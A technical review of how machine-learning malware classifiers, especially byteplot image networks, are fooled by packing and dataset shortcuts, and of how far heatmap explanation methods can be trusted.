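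A classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked benign software wrongly flagged many packed benign programs. When the benign training files were then packed with one group of packers and the malicious ones with another, the classifier learned to call anything from the first group benign and anything from the second malicious, regardless of what the packed program did. The packer was easy to recognise, since a separate classifier trained to identify it had precision and recall above 99.99% for every packer.

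Commercial products seem to have the same fault. The researchers took 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation, packed them with Themida, which software companies use to protect their products, and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of these programs, 564 were each flagged by more than ten antivirus tools, and 553 were each flagged by more than four of six engines whose vendors say they use machine learning on static features.

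Aghakhani and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of including packed benign files in training. False positive and false negative rates stayed relatively low as the share of these files rose, provided that both classes used the same packers. Packers evidently preserve some information that is useful for classification. Most of them, for example, keep the headers of compressed archives in a program's resources. But this information does not necessarily concern what the program does. To check how much the classifier depended on it, the researchers wrote their own packer, which encrypts the whole program and stores it in the overlay. A classifier trained and tested on files from this packer could not tell malicious from benign.

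*Packing Induced Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (Kalapala and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar experiment on images of Windows programs. Kalapala and Zhang gradually increased a convolutional network's exposure to packed benign software during training and tested how well it could separate packed malware from packed benign files. The true negative rate, the share of benign files correctly identified as benign, improved at first and then became unstable. The researchers attribute the instability to packing artefacts that came to dominate what the network had learned.

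This result is less encouraging than the one from hand-built features. One possible reason is that a list of features can record exactly an archive header or text string that survives packing, whereas resizing an image may blur it into its surroundings. The two studies also used different files and packers, so the difference may not come from the use of images. Adding packed benign files helps a detector up to a point, and an image-based detector may reach that point sooner.

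### Packers that were absent from training

Kalapala and Zhang's other experiment tested the network on packers that were not in its training data. It performed well on the packers it was trained on but very poorly on the others. Rietveldt, the Delft student who studied packed malware, describes its performance on unseen packers as close to random.

Aghakhani and colleagues found the same weakness in feature-based detectors, though it varied widely between packers. They left one packer at a time out of the training data and tested on it. The false positive rate was 43.65% for tElock, 47.49% for PECompact and 83.06% for kkrunchy, but between about 5% and 17% for the other six packers. When they trained on all their laboratory packers and tested on packed files collected from users, the classifier missed 41.98% of the malware. This matters because many malware authors write their own packing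 routines.

Unfamiliar packing can cause false alarms or missed malware, depending on which class the new texture resembles. Flagging every unfamiliar file would not solve this, since it would also flag every legitimate program with an unusual packer.

### UPX halved the scores of one image classifier

In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo, Vinod and Conti (2025) measured how disguising malware affects an image classifier that already handles it well. They built a dataset, VXZoo, of 15,605 Windows samples in 15 groups, using files that the VirusShare repository released from 2015 to 2022. The labels follow the naming scheme of the antivirus company Kaspersky. Some groups are true families, and others are loose categories, such as programs written in Visual Basic. All the files are malicious, so the task is family classification.

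The network was fairly small and inspired by VGG16, with three convolutional blocks and no pretraining. It scored 98% on Malimg and 95% on Microsoft's competition dataset, close to the best published results, so a weak model is unlikely to explain the later failures.

The researchers then altered the samples in two ways. They packed them with UPX, and they imitated metamorphic malware with pymetangine, a tool that replaces individual instructions with equivalent ones. They could apply pymetangine to 83.3% of the samples but could pack only 25.2%, partly because some files were already packed.

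| Training data | Test data | Precision | F<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | Original | 93.4% | 87.8% |
| Original files | Rewritten instructions | 93.2% | 84.7% |
| Original files | Packed with UPX | 39.5% | 35.7% |
| With altered files | Original | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| With altered files | Rewritten instructions | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| With altered files | Packed with UPX | 63.5% | 51.1% |

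Rewriting instructions barely affected the network's performance, and applying the tool two or three times made no significant difference. One would expect this of a method that uses only coarse texture, because swapping a few instructions hardly changes the image. Packing changed the image's texture and shape as well as the file's length, and it lowered the network's precision and F<sub>1</sub> by more than 50 points. According to the abstract, accuracy fell by up to 50%.

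Some of that fall may have other causes. The packed test set contains different files from the original one and lacks four of the 15 groups. If the scoring software averaged over all 15 groups and gave the missing four a zero, even a perfect classifier would have an F<sub>1</sub> of only 73%. The paper doesn't report how the missing groups were scored. A score of 35.7% would be poor even if the maximum were 73%.

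Brosolo and colleagues used three kinds of heatmap to see which parts of the image mattered. HiResCAM marks the areas that contributed most to the predicted class, SHAP estimates each area's contribution by averaging over many altered copies of the image, and occlusion maps show how the prediction changes when part of the image is covered. For the group AntiFW, all three highlighted the header at the top of the image, the only part that did not look obfuscated. For the worm Debris, they highlighted an empty region just after the header that is peculiar to that family. For Lamer, a category that Kaspersky defines by shared techniques, the heatmaps showed no consistent pattern, although the network classified those files reasonably well.

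Once the files were packed, the network's emphasis moved from the top of the image towards the bottom. The researchers explain that UPX rewrites the header and sections but copies the overlay unchanged, so only the end of the file still looks familiar. The F<sub>1</sub> of 35.7% does not support Rietveldt's later summary that the network kept its accuracy by shifting its focus. An attacker can also change the overlay more freely than any other part of the file.

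The researchers propose adding packed and rewritten versions of some training samples to the training set, which requires no new malware. This raised F<sub>1</sub> on packed files by 15.4 points and precision by 24.0, with almost no effect on the original files. The paper's text reports an accuracy gain of about 30%, which matches neither measure in its results table. The researchers also used the same packer, UPX, for both the packed test files and the augmented training data. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to handle a packer it was trained on, but not whether this training would help against a different packer.

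### Networks transferred between packers that kept the file's structure

Rietveldt's thesis covers eleven packing configurations, including three modes of UPX and four variants of XOR encryption. Rietveldt trained one ResNet-18 on unpacked files and a separate one on the output of each packer, then tested every network on every kind of file. Each original program and its packed versions stayed on the same side of the train-test split, so no network was tested on a packed copy of a program it had trained on.

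The table gives the macro-F<sub>1</sub> for five of the twelve networks. Rows show the training files and columns the test files.

| Trained on | Unpacked | XOR, random key | ZIP | UPX | MPRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | 1.000 | 0.744 | 0.713 | 0.002 | 0.097 |
| XOR, random key | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.705 | 0.049 | 0.159 |
| ZIP | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.998 | 0.090 | 0.076 |
| UPX | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.947 | 0.000 |
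| MPRESS | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.038 | 0.997 |

Each network did well on files packed the same way as its training files. Networks trained on unpacked, XOR or ZIP files also worked on the other two types, because XOR and ZIP changed only the code section in this dataset. UPX and MPRESS rearrange the whole file, and networks trained on either one scored near zero on every other type, as did the other networks when tested on UPX or MPRESS files. With 14 equally common classes, random guessing would give a macro-F<sub>1</sub> of about 0.07, and putting every file in one class would give about 0.01. The near-zero scores suggest that the networks put most of the unfamiliar files into a few wrong classes.

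Transfer was limited even between modes of a single packer, UPX. Networks trained on ordinary UPX and on its slower "brute" mode scored 0.75 and 0.83 on each other's files, but only about 0.35 on files compressed with LZMA. UPX also lowered scores when the training and test files came from the same mode, to 0.947 for ordinary UPX, 0.863 for brute and 0.796 for LZMA. All of that loss was in four families of Linux malware, while the Windows classes and the benign Linux files still got perfect scores.

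The XOR results contain a clearer case of a packing shortcut. If the encryption key never changes, identical code becomes identical encrypted bytes, so two variants of a family still match after encryption, which a random key for each file prevents. Rietveldt tested whether the networks relied on these matches by replacing the encrypted code with random noise. The F<sub>1</sub> of networks trained on random keys barely changed, staying at about 0.98, while that of networks trained on fixed keys fell to 0.95 and 0.88. Rietveldt concludes that the fixed-key networks had learned patterns specific to those keys.

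The transfer scores are consistent with this. On unpacked files, the two networks trained on files encrypted with random keys scored 0.975 and 0.923, and the two trained on files encrypted with fixed keys scored 0.670 and 0.812. Random keys made the code section useless during training, so those networks had to rely on parts of the file that unpacked programs also have. The fixed-key networks relied partly on encrypted patterns that are absent from unpacked files.

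Rietveldt also used noise to cover the data sections, which hold a program's constants and variables. This reduced F<sub>1</sub> only to 0.96 for unpacked files, but to 0.82 on average for XOR and 0.86 for ZIP and the similar zlib. The networks evidently relied more on the data when the code was unreadable. The heatmap method ScoreCAM was misleading here, because it still highlighted the compressed code even though covering that code changed nothing. The noise may have somewhat understated the code's importance, since compressed code already looks like noise.

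These networks started from random weights, and each was trained on only one kind of packing. Pretraining or training on many packers at once might improve transfer, but the thesis tests neither. Its synthetic files are also unusually alike, which probably makes the failures more informative than the successes, because a network that cannot recognise a UPX-packed near-copy of its training files is unlikely to do better with real malware.

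### Why early work found byteplots resistant to obfuscation

These results seem to contradict a claim made since the field began. As Brosolo and colleagues recount, Nataraj and colleagues said in 2011 that their texture method withstood common obfuscation such as encrypted sections, and reported 98% accuracy on Malimg. Vasan and colleagues later combined several convolutional networks and, again starting from Malimg, scored over 99% on unpacked malware and over 98% on packed malware. A 2024 system built on pretrained networks, including VGG16 and ResNet50, reportedly scored 99.36% on Malimg and 92.11% on malware from the field, and was also claimed to resist obfuscation.

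Malimg has no benign files, so it cannot be used to test whether a detector would wrongly flag legitimate programs that use the same packers as the malware. Such false positives are the main harm of packing bias. Packing can even make family classification easier. If all variants of a family are packed with the same packer and settings, the packed files may resemble one another as much as the originals did. In VXZoo, every sample of the virus Elkern was already packed with UPX, so a network could learn to associate UPX's layout with Elkern. It would then classify those files correctly, but might also assign other UPX-packed malware to Elkern.

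The fixed-key experiment in Delft fits the older claim quite well. Encrypted sections can keep a recognisable texture across variants if the encryption is weak or repetitive. The claim fails when the packing differs between training and testing, and a random split of one old collection rarely tests that.

Rietveldt also lists the study by Alkhateeb and colleagues among those that found networks robust to packing. But their networks decided only whether a file was packed, and the good results on unknown packers claimed in their abstract are for the same task. Doing well at this task doesn't show that a network can tell whether a packed program is malicious. The evidence Rietveldt cites against robustness includes a 2025 comparison by Gibert and colleagues, in which greyscale image detectors coped worse with packing than the other static methods.

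### Benign and malicious files from different sources

Malicious and benign files in a dataset can differ in packing and other properties for reasons unrelated to malice. In a review of security papers, Arp and colleagues describe ten common errors in machine learning for security, several of which concern data collection. Sampling bias means that the collected files do not represent those the detector will meet. Label inaccuracy means that some files are mislabeled. Data snooping means that training uses information that would not be available in practice, such as files that appeared after the ones the detector is tested on. Spurious correlations are shortcuts, which arose in their Android example because the malicious and benign apps came from different stores.

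Windows datasets have an equivalent problem. Malware is easy to obtain in bulk from repositories, but nobody maintains a similar public archive of benign programs, many of which are under copyright. Researchers have therefore often copied the executables from a Windows installation. Those files share a publisher, a compiler, copyright notices and much of their code. A classifier can separate them from malware by learning what Microsoft's software looks like, and may then flag benign programs from other companies as malware.

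*Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (Patel, Lu and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier research in which benign files from a clean Microsoft installation gave the classifier an overly strong signal of this kind. It also cites evidence that collections from public websites are too uniform to produce detectors that work on new malware. The problem can persist in collections that look varied. Of the 4,710 unpacked benign files that Alkhateeb and colleagues used, 91% were Windows system files or .NET programs (written for a Microsoft software platform), and only 428 were general applications. All their unpacked malware came from VirusTotal. This does little harm in a study of packing, but anyone who reused the files to train a malware detector would have the same imbalance in their training data.

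The Cygwin test by Bhodia and colleagues partly checks whether their pretrained network had learned to treat everything except Microsoft's own files as malicious. It evidently had not, since it raised few false alarms on the Cygwin programs. But those programs all came from a single project, so the test provides little evidence about commercial software or packed programs.

Labelling errors can build a packing shortcut into the data. Many researchers label a file malicious if enough antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag it. In a 2013 experiment cited by Aghakhani and colleagues, Nataraj packed 16,663 benign system programs with four packers and submitted them to VirusTotal. For three of the packers, at least ten engines flagged 96.7% of the files. A threshold of ten detections would label nearly all of these benign programs as malware. A classifier that flagged them would be correct according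 to the labels, and a test set labelled the same way could not expose the mistake.

### Training and test files from different periods

A file's age can separate the classes much as its origin can. Software from 2010 and 2020 differs in compilers, libraries and typical size, so if the malware in a dataset is ten years older than the benign files, a classifier may succeed by estimating when each file was made.

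In VXZoo, which Brosolo and colleagues designed to cover several years, a file's age and family are closely linked. All 275 Inject files come from 2017, and 2,984 of the 3,043 Nimnul files come from 2021. Guessing the most common family for a file's year would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 37% for always guessing AntiFW, the largest family. The images aren't labelled with the year, and no one has shown that the network inferred it, but doing so could improve its accuracy on this dataset.

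Random splits also hide the difficulty of detecting a new malware family. A family usually appears, spreads and produces many variants within a short time. If researchers shuffle the files before splitting them, most of the variants end up in the training set, and the test measures only whether the classifier can recognise the rest. A random 80% of VXZoo would contain about 2,430 Nimnul files for training, while a training set of everything up to the end of 2020 would contain 50, which is closer to what a real detector would have had when the family began to spread. Brosolo and colleagues recorded the years so that others could study changes over time, but their own tests do not separate old files from new ones. Chen's random split has the same weakness, which STAMINA avoids by splitting by date.

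Public collections often lack reliable dates. Patel and colleagues suggest splitting by family instead, so that no malware family appears in both training and testing. They worked with 184 families of 10,000 files each. They trained a separate detector on each family and an equal number of benign files, then measured how much of every other family it caught. They used the results to choose sets of training and test families that would be easy, moderately hard or hard to generalise between.

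None of their four detectors used images. Two were versions of MalConv, which reads raw bytes. Another used short byte sequences, and the fourth was XGBoost with hand-built features.

| Split | XGBoost | Byte sequences | MalConv | MalConv GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.64% | 94.87% | 91.14% | 93.29% |
| Easy | 99.08% | 79.48% | 85.88% | 83.43% |
| Medium | 90.80% | 66.06% | 63.81% | 61.51% |
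| Hard | 72.80% | 58.52% | 44.73% | 33.49% |

The paper calls these figures accuracy, but the two below 50% would be worse than guessing on test data that is half malicious, so the figures may instead be the share of malware caught. The researchers chose the families in the hard split to be difficult, so its results do not estimate performance in use. The table is most useful for comparing the detectors. On the ordinary split, the two versions of MalConv and the byte-sequence method are within four points of one another. On the hard split they differ by up to 25 points, and the order of MalConv and its supposedly improved version is reversed. A small lead on a random split may therefore be a poor guide to which detector will cope better with new families.

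Splitting by family also does not remove differences between data sources. Patel and colleagues took their benign files from EMBER, a public benchmark, and their malware from VirusShare. A detector that had learned to tell the two collections apart could use the same shortcut on every family in the test set.

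## Which parts of a file the network relies on

Explanation methods estimate how much each part of an input influenced a prediction, and for images they usually show the result as a heatmap. Chen used one of these methods, LIME, to argue that security analysts could trust the pretrained network. Other researchers have used activation maps, occlusion and integrated gradients to look for shortcuts in malware classifiers. The methods measure different things, and a heatmap can look reasonable but be wrong about which parts of the input influenced the prediction.

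### LIME hides patches and fits a simple model

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works with any network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how it explains a single prediction. LIME divides the image into super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies, turns a random selection of patches grey in each, and records the probability that the classifier gives to the class being explained.

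LIME then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from the patches that are still visible. Let *x* be the original image, *z* an altered copy and *f*(*z*) the classifier's probability for that copy. The list *z′* has a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one. LIME looks for the patch weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_{z,\,z'}\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\big(f(z)-w\cdot z'\big)^2 ,$$

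where *D*(*x*, *z*) is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly distant copies lose importance. To keep the explanation readable, LIME gives a non-zero weight to at most *K* patches. A positive weight means that showing the patch raises the probability of the class, and a negative weight means that showing it lowers the probability.

LIME can expose a shortcut located in a particular part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. Like Chen's, it was a simple classifier that used features from a pretrained Inception network. When 27 people saw ten of its predictions without explanations, 10 of them trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

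A heatmap of patches can miss properties of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of patches cannot explain. File length also affects a whole byteplot, because it changes the scale of the texture throughout. If a network relied on that scale, many patches could get a small positive weight, and the heatmap would not show that file length was the cause.

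### Chen's explanation of one malware image

Chen divided one image from the Lolyda.AA 2 family into 200 patches and applied LIME to it. The network gave the correct family a probability above 99.9%. The heatmap shows patches that supported this prediction in green and the others in red. Most of the image is green. The heatmap for the network's fifth choice, Lolyda.AA 3, is mostly red. Chen concludes that such heatmaps can help analysts find new malware patterns and increase their trust in the network.

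The example does not justify much trust. A mostly green image means that nearly everything in it supported the prediction. One would expect this whether the network had recognised the overall texture, used the scale of the texture, or matched the file to a near-duplicate in its training data. The family is also a poor choice, because the three Lolyda.AA labels already seem to follow the look of the images.

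Chen describes the red areas as not contributing to the decision, but in LIME a negative weight means that the patch counts against the class. A patch that makes no difference has a weight near zero. The explanation for Lolyda.AA 3 also concerns a very small probability, because the four classes below the first choice shared less than 0.1%.

Chen's paper does not report the number of altered copies, the error of the linear fit or *K*, so it is hard to judge how well the linear model matched the network. Most of the 200 patches in Chen's picture are coloured, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used *K* = 10 to explain Inception's predictions for a photograph, so their pictures showed only ten patches. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes how fitting a LIME explanation itself introduces uncertainty. A simple check would be to repeat the procedure with different random copies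 and see whether the same patches stay green.

A grey patch on a photograph hides part of an object, but a mid-grey patch on a byteplot replaces the original bytes with values around 128. The altered image therefore represents a file with different contents, not a file with a part missing.

Chen suggests that analysts could trace an important patch back to the program file. With 200 patches per image, each covers about 250 of the 50,176 pixels, roughly a 16-by-16 square. In a file of 150,000 bytes, that square corresponds to about 28 separate runs of 27 bytes, spaced 384 bytes apart. These fragments are spread over more than 10,000 bytes and may not belong to a single function or data table.

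Even a perfect explanation of this image would describe only one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues say a single explanation is not enough to assess a whole model. They propose a way to choose a varied set of examples for people to inspect. For a malware detector, that set should include errors and benign files, but Chen's example is a correctly classified file from a dataset with no benign class.

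### Activation maps show locations, but only coarsely

Class activation maps use the network's internal values instead of altered images. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed them for networks that average each map of responses in the last convolutional layer and then apply one classification layer. Chen's Inception-V1 has this structure. If *a<sub>k</sub>*(*i*, *j*) is the response of filter *k* at position (*i*, *j*) and *w<sub>c,k</sub>* is the weight that class *c* gives to that filter, the activation map is

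$$M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k(i,j).$$

The network's class score, before conversion to a probability, equals the average of *M<sub>c</sub>* over all positions plus the constant *b<sub>c</sub>*, so the map shows exactly how much each position contributes to the score. To display the map, a program enlarges it to the size of the input image.

The enlargement makes the map look more precise than it is. Zhou and colleagues give a map resolution of 7 by 7 for the original Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), so each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 input pixels, or about 3,000 bytes in a byteplot of a 150,000-byte file. Each cell also responds to pixels outside its own square, because earlier layers combine information from a wider area.

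Grad-CAM extends the idea to other network designs by replacing the weights with gradients averaged over each map. A gradient measures how much the class score would change if a response changed slightly. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each response by its own gradient (*Through the Static*, 2025). *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that HiResCAM reflects the locations used by any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, and that Grad-CAM has no such guarantee.

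Cardeira chose HiResCAM for the Delft networks because of this proof. In a standard ResNet-18, though, the gradient is the same at every position of a map, so HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the original activation map differ only in scale and in how they display negative values. All the heatmaps had a resolution of 7 by 7, which Cardeira considers too coarse for in-depth interpretation.

The entropy networks' heatmaps differed more between malware families than the greyscale networks' did. Cardeira calls this the strongest evidence in the thesis that a network had learned the structure of each family. However, it is not strong evidence against shortcuts. A heatmap shows where a network responded but not which property it responded to, so a network that relied on file length could also have a different heatmap for each family.

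### Occlusion measures the effect of covering an area

Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced for photographs, covers one area at a time with a grey square and records the change in the classifier's output. If *x<sub>R</sub>* is the image with area *R* covered, the importance of that area for class *c* is

$$I_R=p_c(x)-p_c(x_R).$$

Repeating this for every position of the square gives a heatmap. Unlike an activation map, it shows how the network's output changes when the input changes. But it can miss a pattern that appears twice in the file. If the network needs only one copy, covering either one changes nothing, so the heatmap marks both as unimportant. LIME can do better here because some of its altered versions of the file hide both copies.

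Cardeira's results show that the two kinds of map can differ. On files packed with UPX or MPRESS, the greyscale networks' activation maps highlighted the bottom of the image, where these packers put their unpacking routine. Blacking out the bottom 32 of 224 rows lowered accuracy from 100% to 85% for MPRESS but had almost no effect for UPX. Either the UPX network did not rely on that area or the rest of the image contained the same information.

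### Integrated gradients follow a path from a baseline

Gradients alone can miss important features. Suppose a network's output rises with an input until the input reaches 1 and then stays flat:

$$F(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x).$$

At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if the input fell to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this problem by averaging gradients along a straight path from a neutral input, the baseline *x′*, to the real input *x*. The attribution of feature *i* is

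$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions of all features add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property called completeness.

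A computer approximates the integral by averaging over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of its value, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up correctly.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline cannot show that a byteplot network uses zero padding. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline, which shows no objects. In a byteplot, however, black pixels are zero bytes, which fill padding and many unused gaps. For these pixels, the input value *x<sub>i</sub>* equals the baseline value *x′<sub>i</sub>*, so their attribution is exactly zero however much the network depends on them.

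### Two raw-byte detectors gave weight to unused gaps

Perasso and colleagues used integrated gradients to measure how much two malware detectors, MalConv and BBDNN, relied on parts of a file that should not matter. Both detectors were trained on the EMBER benchmark, and neither uses images or pretraining on photographs. They read a file's raw bytes in order and turn each byte into a short list of numbers before applying convolutional layers. MalConv has one convolutional layer and reads the first 1 MB of a file. BBDNN is deeper but reads only the first 100 KB.

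The test files were 210 malicious programs, 30 from each of seven categories such as ransomware and keyloggers, and 210 benign programs from the system folder of a new Windows 11 installation. The baseline was a file containing only a special symbol, number 256, which is not a byte value, so zero bytes differ from the baseline and can receive attribution. The researchers calculated 50 gradients along the path from the baseline to each file.

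They then divided each file into regions. For a region *R* and a set *X* of files, they calculated

$$r_R=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{\lVert \mathrm{IG}_R(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x)\rVert^2},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared attributions in the region and the denominator is the same sum for the whole input. The last two columns of the table follow from the published shares.

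| Detector and files | Code | Slack bytes | DOS part | Everything else | Code minus slack and DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| MalConv, malicious | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BBDNN, benign | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| BBDNN, malicious | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The code section received about half of the attribution in every case. Slack bytes, the unused gaps at the ends of sections, received much more on benign files than on malicious ones. These gaps usually make up little of a file. For example, five sections with an average gap of 256 bytes would leave 1,280 slack bytes, or about 1.3% of the 100 KB that BBDNN reads. If the benign files had gaps of about this size, 41% of the attribution would be far out of proportion to the number of slack bytes. The paper does not report how many slack bytes the files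 contained.

Perasso and colleagues calculate an aggregate score by subtracting the shares of the DOS part, the slack bytes and the overlay from the code's share. A positive score means the code received more attribution than the three suspect regions together. They report 0.2939 for MalConv and 0.2502 for BBDNN, but the shares in their table give averages of about 0.291 and 0.232. The paper doesn't explain the difference. BBDNN's average also doesn't show its result on benign files, where the slack bytes and the DOS part together received almost as much attribution as the code.

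The score excludes about a third of the attribution on malicious files, which fell in regions such as the main headers and the other sections. Some of these regions may also contain shortcuts, and Perasso and colleagues think it very likely that the detectors had learned other shortcuts. Squaring the attributions gives large individual values more influence, so one byte with an attribution of 10 counts as much as a hundred bytes with an attribution of 1. It also removes the sign, so the shares do not show whether the slack bytes pushed a prediction towards "benign" or "malicious".

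Attribution to the code section is not always a good sign. Some malware renames or removes the usual code section, so the researchers counted the first executable section as code. In a packed file, that section may contain only the unpacking routine or compressed data, so a detector that recognised the packer could still score well.

The overlay received zero attribution from both detectors, but this does not show that they would ignore it. Of the 420 files, 283 were longer than BBDNN's input limit and 100 were longer than MalConv's, so in those files the detectors could not read an overlay at the end. (In an earlier preprint, Perasso and colleagues had said that most of the files were longer than 1 MB.)

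Perasso and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary. They acknowledge that the dataset is small, that the analysis covers only two detectors, and that the score does not correct for input length, so large sections that fit within the limit contribute more. They also did not alter the slack bytes to see whether the predictions would change.

The results may not apply to byteplot networks, because resizing the image may hide many of the gaps that a raw-byte detector can read exactly. After resizing, a 236-byte gap covers less than one row in the image of a 150,000-byte file, and a few pixels or fewer in the images of much larger files.

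### Blacking out rows created images unlike the training data

Cardeira's thesis contains an explanation that could have misled researchers. To test whether the networks relied on headers or padding, Cardeira blacked out rows at the top or bottom of the images and measured accuracy without retraining. The accuracy of entropy networks for four packing methods changed greatly.

| Packing | Unaltered | Top 4 rows black | Top 16 black | Top 32 black | Bottom 16 black |
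|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 100% | 7% | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| ZIP | 100% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 19% |
| UPX | 100% | 97% | 44% | 63% | 100% |
| MPRESS | 100% | 100% | 23% | 40% | 23% |

With 14 classes, guessing would be right 7% of the time. Blacking out the top four rows, less than 2% of the image, ruined the accuracy of the zlib and ZIP networks, but so did blacking out the bottom, so these networks cannot have depended entirely on the file header at the top. By Cardeira's calculation, the header also affects very little of the encoded image: at most two pixels for a ZIP header of up to 30 bytes, and at most one for a zlib header of up to 4 bytes.

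A better explanation is that the altered images were unlike anything in the training data. Compressed data has high entropy, so the zlib and ZIP images were bright almost everywhere, with dark pixels only in a thin strip of padding at the bottom. None of the training images had a black band at the top. Accuracy on the UPX and MPRESS images rose when Cardeira blacked out the top 32 rows instead of the top 16, which also fits this explanation. That rise would be strange if the test measured only the loss of useful information.

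The cropping test mentioned earlier removed the padding instead of covering it. Cardeira cropped the bottom 10 rows, enlarged the images to their original size and trained new networks from scratch, which reached 99.6% accuracy for zlib and 99.8% for ZIP. Cardeira concludes that blacking out bands was an invalid way to explain these networks.

The cropping test does not prove that the original networks never used the padding, because the new networks may have learned to use information that the original ones ignored. Cardeira also did not crop the top rows, so the argument that the networks do not rely on headers depends on the headers' small size and on the odd pattern of the blackout results.

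Blacking out rows affected the greyscale networks much less. Except for MPRESS, blacking out up to 32 rows lowered their accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. But Cardeira used 40 images per family for this test, including some from the training data. The zlib network scored 89% on the unaltered images, compared with 49.6% in cross-validation. If four fifths of the images came from the training data and the network classified them all correctly, its expected accuracy would be about 90%. The test may therefore have measured mainly how well the network recognised images it had memorised.

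### Retraining separates missing information from unfamiliar images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar images can reduce a network's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs classified only 0.5% of these images correctly. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on unaltered photographs. Most of the original fall therefore occurred because the images looked unfamiliar, not because information was lost.

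ROAR (remove and retrain) is a test of explanation methods that rank pixels by importance. Researchers use a method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked ones, and train a new network on the altered images. Replacing the pixels chosen by a good ranking should reduce accuracy more than replacing pixels chosen at random. On three photograph collections, integrated gradients and two other basic methods did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combined many noisy estimates did much better.

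ROAR has limits too. Hooker and colleagues point out that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanation, and that accuracy may stay high if the remaining pixels contain the same information as the removed ones. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR more as a test of which features matter in a dataset than of which features a particular network uses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the test has a persistent bias related to how blurry the explanations are.

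### What would support a claim about feature use

Researchers can use a heatmap to choose which region of a file to test. To show that the network uses that region, they need to change the region realistically, compare the effect with a baseline, and retrain the network. Slack bytes are a convenient example because researchers can change them without affecting the program.

As with file length, researchers could begin by training a simple classifier on the suspected shortcut alone, in this case the slack bytes. If it did well, they could replace the slack bytes in each test file with those from a randomly chosen file of either class. This keeps the contents realistic but breaks their connection with the label. As a baseline, they could swap the same number of bytes between files in other regions. That might break the programs, but a static detector never runs them. The test files should have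 no near-duplicates in the training data.

They would then train several new networks, each from different random starting weights, on files whose slack bytes had been shuffled in the same way. The two tests support different conclusions.

| Original network on changed files | Networks retrained on changed files | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls more than in the baseline | Accuracy falls | The original network used the region, and the rest of the file does not fully replace it |
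| Accuracy falls more than in the baseline | Accuracy recovers | The original network probably used the region, but a network can do without it |
| No clear fall | Accuracy stays high | There is no sign that the network needed the region, though it may have used it alongside duplicate information |
| No clear fall | Accuracy falls | The results conflict, and the researchers should check the retraining |

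If the replacement looks unnatural, a network that merely reacted to unfamiliar inputs could also produce the result in the second row, as in Cardeira's blackout test. Realistic replacements and a suitable baseline are therefore as important as retraining.

For a network like Chen's, most of this would take little computation, because only the last layer needs retraining. But if the frozen layers responded badly to the changed images, a new last layer might not correct for it, so a recovery in accuracy would be more informative than a fall.

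## Tests with altered images and altered files

Chen's 2018 paper left tests on deliberately altered malware to future research, so its accuracies apply only to unaltered files. The "resiliency" part of the 2019 overview describes a study by Chen and three co-authors, but that study used logs of what ransomware did while it ran, not images of program files. They trained a generative network, which produces new samples resembling its training data, to create artificial ransomware logs. They started from a generator trained on photographs, so transfer learning helped the attacker in this study. They tested five classifiers on the generated logs.

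| Classifier | Accuracy on real logs | False positive rate | Generated logs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-CNN | 98.90% | 3.00% | 0% |
| XGBoost | 98.41% | 0.32% | 12.73% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 98.65% | 4.94% | 0% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 98.81% | 4.32% | 0% |
| Support vector machine, radial | 98.97% | 2.28% | 100% |

(Text-CNN is a convolutional network that reads a log as text. The other four classifiers used the features it had learned.)

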